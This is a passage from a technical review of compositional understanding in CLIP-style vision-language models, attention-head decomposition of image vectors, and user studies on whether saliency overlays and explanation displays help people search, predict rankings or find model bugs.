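Newer models and training methods are better at telling correct captions from altered ones, but the improvement is uneven. According to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), a large SigLIP model scores the correct caption higher 87% of the time when the wrong one adds a detail, 84% when it replaces one, and 73% when it swaps two. Guessing would give 50%. The paper's own training method mainly improves how well the model matches attributes to objects. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that its retraining of CLIP raises results on ARO, a common set of tests, by 21.9% for word order and 14.4% for relations, but only 5.8% for attributes.

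Current models still do better on the parts of a description than on the whole. In one test in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026), SigLIP 2 scored 33.7 on the parts and 18.9 on the combination, and a Qwen3 model scored 45.4 and 33.1. CE-CLIP, a version of CLIP retrained for compositional descriptions, scored higher on the combination (49.9) than on the parts (38.5). A dual encoder can therefore avoid this weakness, but a newer or larger model doesn't necessarily avoid it.

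Swapping the words and searching again tests whether the model uses their order. If "horse on man" returns the same list as "man on horse", the model may be ignoring the order, or the collection may have no photo of a horse on a man, which makes riders the best available answer to both queries. The test is only informative with images of both arrangements, such as a mug on a book and a book on a mug. Comparing the swap with a paraphrase that keeps the meaning also helps. If changing "a mug on a book" to "a book with a mug on it" affects the scores more than changing it to "a book on a mug" does, the relation has very little influence.

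### Splitting the image vector by attention head

All these checks require altered inputs or an altered model because a heatmap shows where the evidence is, but not what kind it is. Heat on a mug could come from its colour, its shape or the writing on it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, separate these kinds of evidence by splitting up the image vector.

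Each layer of a vision transformer adds its output to a running total, and the output of an attention layer is a sum over heads and patches. The image vector v is therefore also a sum:

v = r + Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i c_i,l,h

Here c_i,l,h is what head h in layer l contributes from patch i, and r contains the output of the feed-forward blocks and the summary token's starting vector. The contributions lie in the same space as the text vectors, so the dot product of c_i,l,h with the query vector measures how much that head and patch add to the match. Summing these products over all heads gives a heatmap of the patches, and summing them over all patches gives one number per head.

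Gandelsman and colleagues found that most of the direct effect comes from the last four attention layers. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward blocks with their averages, ViT-L/14's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%.

To find out what each head does, they used a list of 3,498 descriptions, most of them written by ChatGPT. For each head, an algorithm picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in the head's output across many images, removes that direction, and repeats. One head's top descriptions were all about colours, while those of other heads were about textures, shapes, numbers of objects, places or letters of the alphabet. If most of the score for "doll" came from the letters head, that would suggest the model was responding to the writing on the sign, even before anyone covered it.

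They tested the labels on Waterbirds, a set of photos that shows water birds and land birds against both water and land backgrounds. CLIP often uses the background to name the bird. For ViT-L/14, replacing the contributions of the location heads with their averages raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten random heads gave at most 57.7% in five attempts. The gains were smaller in the other two models, about 12 points in ViT-B/16 and 6 in ViT-H/14.

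Heads could also help with a problem that overlays can't solve. Two images share no pixels, so their heatmaps can't be subtracted, but both images pass through the same heads. For the query "red mug on a wooden table", with the mug on wood in A and on steel in B, the split might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Heads | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
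| Colours | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Textures | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Locations | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Everything else | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Score | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The texture heads score A higher, and the location heads score B slightly higher. Gandelsman and colleagues used single heads to find images similar to a given one. In their examples, a colour head returned pictures with similar colours, and a counting head returned pictures with the same number of objects. They did not use the split to compare two search results.

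The split covers only direct contributions. If an early layer detects wood and a late head passes that information on, the split attributes the whole contribution to the late head. Many heads have no clear role, and the list of descriptions limits how good the labels can be. The method also doesn't split the query vector, so it can't show whether the text encoder lost the difference between "man on horse" and "horse on man". Checking that still requires swapping the words in the query.

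## Do these displays help people?

An explanation can match the model closely without helping anyone, so researchers have to study people using it. It might help a searcher find the wanted image sooner, or help a developer predict how the model will rank images or notice when the model is wrong. For image ranking, there is some evidence of faster searching, but little of it concerns the displays themselves. The evidence on prediction is mixed, and none of the studies below directly tests whether people notice a faulty ranking.

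### Finding the image sooner

Dravilas and colleagues tested InfoCIR with eight master's students in artificial intelligence. In each task, students started with a realistic photo of a porcupine or a Boston terrier and had five minutes to find a cartoon-like picture of the same animal in ImageNet-R, a collection of stylised images. They reworded the query until the target appeared among the first three results. Each student had only the search box and results for one animal, and the full system for the other.

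| | Search box only | Full InfoCIR |
|---|---|---|
| Students who found the target | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Average time | 277 s | 133 s |
| Average number of queries | 7.4 | 3.3 |

Seven students were faster with the full system, and the eighth ran out of time in both sessions. If neither session had an advantage, all seven would be faster in the same session only about once in 64 tries, so something in the second session probably helped.

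It is much harder to say what helped, because students always used the search box alone first. Half of them started with the porcupine and half with the terrier, which balanced the difficulty of the animals but not the effect of practice. Several students learned during the study that naming the category works better than describing the animal, and anyone who worked that out in the first session could use it in the second.

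The full system also combined the overlay, the token chart and the rank grid with a word cloud, a map of the collection and the language model that rewrites queries. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the explanation panel from that of the rewriter. The rewriter alone could plausibly account for most of the gain, because it proposes texts meant to fit the picture the student has marked.

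The students' own accounts are consistent with this. Five of the eight said the rewriting panel was the most helpful part. The students used the token chart and the rank grid less often because many found them slow to interpret, and one said the saliency map "takes too much time to deal with". But two students who spent longer on the token chart and the grid said these helped them understand how small changes in wording affected the ranking.

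Dravilas and colleagues argue that a user has to diagnose a failed search before improving it, so success at rewriting reflects the whole dashboard. But a user can also accept a suggested rewrite and see the target rise without working out why the first search failed. A fairer test would compare the rewriter alone, the explanation panel alone, both and neither, in random order and with far more than eight people.

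*Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Vasu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to testing overlays on their own. In the study, 476 crowd workers searched with an example image instead of words. For example, a worker might see a photo containing a fork and have to find at least 12 more pictures of forks among about 123,000 COCO photos. The worker marked results as relevant or not, and the system trained a small classifier on those marks to rerank the images. Each worker did one search with overlays and one without, for different objects and in random order.

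For objects that usually appear in cluttered scenes, such as forks, chairs and toasters, workers found an average of 18.9 images with overlays and 17.7 without. The p-value was 0.09, which is significant only because Vasu and colleagues set their threshold at 0.1 instead of the usual 0.05. For small objects the averages were 18.6 and 17.9, with a p-value of 0.18. In uncluttered scenes the overlays didn't help and may have done some harm. Vasu and colleagues also based their choice of objects on a pilot in which overlays had helped more in busy images, so an ordinary mix of searches would probably show a smaller benefit.

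An earlier and much smaller study, *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval* (Dong, Collins and Hoogs, 2019), suggests how overlays can make results worse. It ran 12 searches with the same kind of feedback, with three workers per search in each condition. Overlays improved the results for six searches and worsened them for five. In the broccoli search, the share of correct images in the top 50 rose from 36% to 52% with overlays and to 44% without. In most of the searches that went badly, workers were less confident that the system had matched the right object, which suggests that the overlays often missed it. Dong and colleagues suspect that workers then marked correct images as irrelevant, which trained the classifier on wrong labels.

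The overlays in those searches may have been faithful, since the background could have caused the match. The workers' mistake was to assume that an image matched for a bad reason must be a bad result. Someone who searches for "red mug" and sees the curtain highlighted could make the same mistake and discard a photo of the right mug.

### Predicting the model

Zhao and colleagues asked 34 people to guess which of two captions CLIP would score higher for an image. Participants were right 67.6% of the time without explanations and 80.0% of the time with explanations from Grad-ECLIP. Each person answered only five questions per condition, so the gain was 21 more correct answers out of 170.

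The study rotated its ten images between the conditions, so easier pictures can't explain the gain, but practice might. Everyone answered the questions without explanations first, because Zhao and colleagues didn't want the explanations to influence people's initial idea of the model. Participants also saw a few examples with CLIP's actual scores before each set. By the time they reached the explained set, they had already made five guesses and seen a second batch of scores.

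The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The reported result, t(33) = 1.904 with p = 0.032, comes from a one-sided test, which counts only improvements. Counting changes in either direction gives a p-value of about 0.065. A one-sided test can be reasonable when only an improvement matters, but practice would also improve the results, so a low p-value wouldn't show that the explanations were responsible.

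A control group shown uninformative maps would have helped test whether any map at all makes people pay closer attention. In the experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), one group saw the classifier's explanations during training, another saw none, and a control group saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture regardless of the classifier. In one experiment, people who saw the uninformative maps were worse at predicting the classifier's output than people who saw no maps.

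The Grad-ECLIP study is about choosing a caption for an image, so even a flawless version wouldn't cover image search, where the engine chooses images for a query. In search, the overlays can't be compared patch by patch, and the shared-content offset doesn't cancel out.

Plummer and colleagues tested something much closer to a ranking in *Why do These Match?* (2019). They showed 59 people an image A and two candidates, B and C, and asked which candidate an image similarity model had scored as the better match. One model scored how well pieces of clothing go together, and the other compared animals. Some participants saw only the images, while others also saw RISE overlays, random overlays, or a word such as "striped" that the paper's method had picked to explain the match.

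| Display | Clothing: correct | Clothing: found it helpful | Animals: correct | Animals: found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | – | 42.0% | – |
| Random overlays | 66.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| RISE overlays | 56.7% | 100% | 53.8% | 87.5% |
| Explanatory word | 68.9% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 87.5% |
| RISE overlays and word | 70.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 62.5% |

On clothing, people who saw the overlays predicted the ranking less well than people who saw none, yet all of them called the overlays helpful. On animals, the overlays raised accuracy by almost 12 points, but random overlays raised it by 8. These differences could easily be noise, since the study split 59 people over seven versions, or about eight per version, but the gap between how helpful the overlays felt and how much they helped is harder to dismiss.

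Poor faithfulness doesn't seem to be the reason, since RISE had the best deletion and insertion scores of the four overlay methods that Plummer and colleagues compared on the clothing images. They suggest that people misread why regions were highlighted. The overlays also show where each match comes from but not which match is stronger, and match strength determines the order. A single word did better on both collections, perhaps because it identifies what mattered about the dress, such as its stripes, as well as where to look.

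Other tests of prediction used image classifiers, and they give little reason to expect better results. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), overlays improved people's predictions of a classifier's output, but only to 60.7% accuracy. When the classifier was wrong, which is when a developer most needs an explanation, people did no better than chance. They predicted correctly 43.8% of the time when it had missed an object and 49.2% of the time when it had reported one that wasn't there.

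The token charts and pair tables have had even less testing. In *MultiViz* (2022), Liang and colleagues built and tested a tool for explaining models that combine text with images or other data. On questions about pictures, users who saw only the importance of single words and regions predicted the model's answer 55% of the time. Adding the links between words and regions raised this to 65%, and the full tool, which also shows internal features and their weights, reached 82%. Baniecki and colleagues cite these "extensive user studies" as showing that displays of pairwise interactions are necessary. But each version had three users and 20 questions, so adding the links led to an average of two more correct answers per person. This result is encouraging for word-region displays, but the study is far too small to show that they are necessary.

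*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (March 2026), a preregistered study, gave each person 20 training and 20 test questions, which is more sensible than five. It treats the ability to predict a model as a minimum requirement for an explanation, but warns that predicting a model well doesn't necessarily make people and AI work better together.

### Noticing when the model is wrong

A searcher who asked for a red mug and got a blue one can see the error without a heatmap. Explanations are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model makes a systematic error, such as matching snow when someone searches for a snowboard, that will affect other searches too.

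For classifiers, saliency maps have the best support as a way to find bugs and biases. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without maps. Of those 47, 55% found some benefit, 70% found no effect in at least one condition or measure, and 30% found some harm. A study could report more than one outcome. The benefits were most consistent when people had to find a bug or a bias. People who saw maps were more likely to report that a classifier relied on something irrelevant in the picture, and less likely to recommend a biased model for sale, though they still didn't reject it completely.

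The maps helped much less when people had to understand why a model confused two similar classes, such as two species of fox. Müller suggests that the maps looked almost identical for correct and incorrect predictions. A search ranking poses a similar problem when the top results all show red mugs and every map highlights the mug. The review left out image retrieval, so it can't settle whether the same is true of search, but I expect search overlays to be better at revealing a crude bias that affects many searches than at explaining why one good result ranked above another.

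According to Müller, interviews with AI developers showed that seeing an apparent problem in a few maps could also keep them from looking for other bugs, and that they often could not tell whether the problem affected the whole dataset. The maps were little help with some faults, such as wrong labels in the training data. In those cases, people tended to ignore the maps and judge the model by its answers.

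Liang and colleagues describe a case where a display did help users find a real bug. Three users examined the five internal features most active on a model's wrong answers and noticed that two concerned colour, especially blue. The model correctly answered only 5.5% of the questions involving blue. The cause was a mistake in widely used software that had swapped the red and blue channels of every image. Users might well have missed this with overlays alone, because the model often connected the right words with the right regions and failed only when it named the colour.

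Letting people manipulate the displays also has drawbacks. *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025) studied 24 people who used interactive heatmaps and other explanations to identify birds. The participants found relevant information quickly and had more control, but the interaction also created new difficulties, and the paper recommends choosing default views carefully. Half of the students who tried InfoCIR needed some time to explore its panels before settling on a few.

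### Maps that resemble human attention

People may trust an overlay because it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. CLIP's attributions can also resemble the way people's gaze changes over time. In an August 2026 study by Shankar and colleagues, the maps favoured a cake before the sentence mentioned it, much as people's eyes had.

Before the sentence named the target object, the object's lead in share of positive attribution was 0.267 larger after verbs like "eat" than after verbs like "move" (p < 0.001). Once the sentence named it, the difference shrank to 0.033, which was not significant. A map of what stands out visually in the scene can't produce this pattern, because such a map doesn't change with the verb.

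The maps do resemble human gaze, but the study didn't compare them with the computation that produced CLIP's score. It also assumes that attribution is a reasonable counterpart to gaze. Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may simply have learned that "eat" and "cake" often occur together. They left out a fifth model because its maps gave the target object negative values from the verb onwards, which they attributed to a fault in the model or the procedure. They may be right, but if the model does work that way, its maps could be faithful despite looking strange.

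Conversely, a model can answer correctly while relying on different parts of a picture than people do. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which explains models that answer questions about pictures, includes an example where people focused on the players on a sports court, while the model relied on the court's surface and lines and answered correctly. The model's map would score badly for resemblance to human attention, although the court is good evidence for the sport.

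Müller reports that people tend to infer that a model is correct when its map highlights informative areas, and that maps can make them agree with wrong predictions. In one study, maps led even medical experts to see disease in normal images. Ratings of how good a map looks are therefore a poor substitute for testing what people can do with it. *Saliency-R1* reports that 12 volunteers, shown ten examples, rated its maps 4.5 out of 5 and the original model's maps 3.6. The volunteers judged whether the maps were coherent and relevant to the question, which is close to judging whether the maps matched their expectations.
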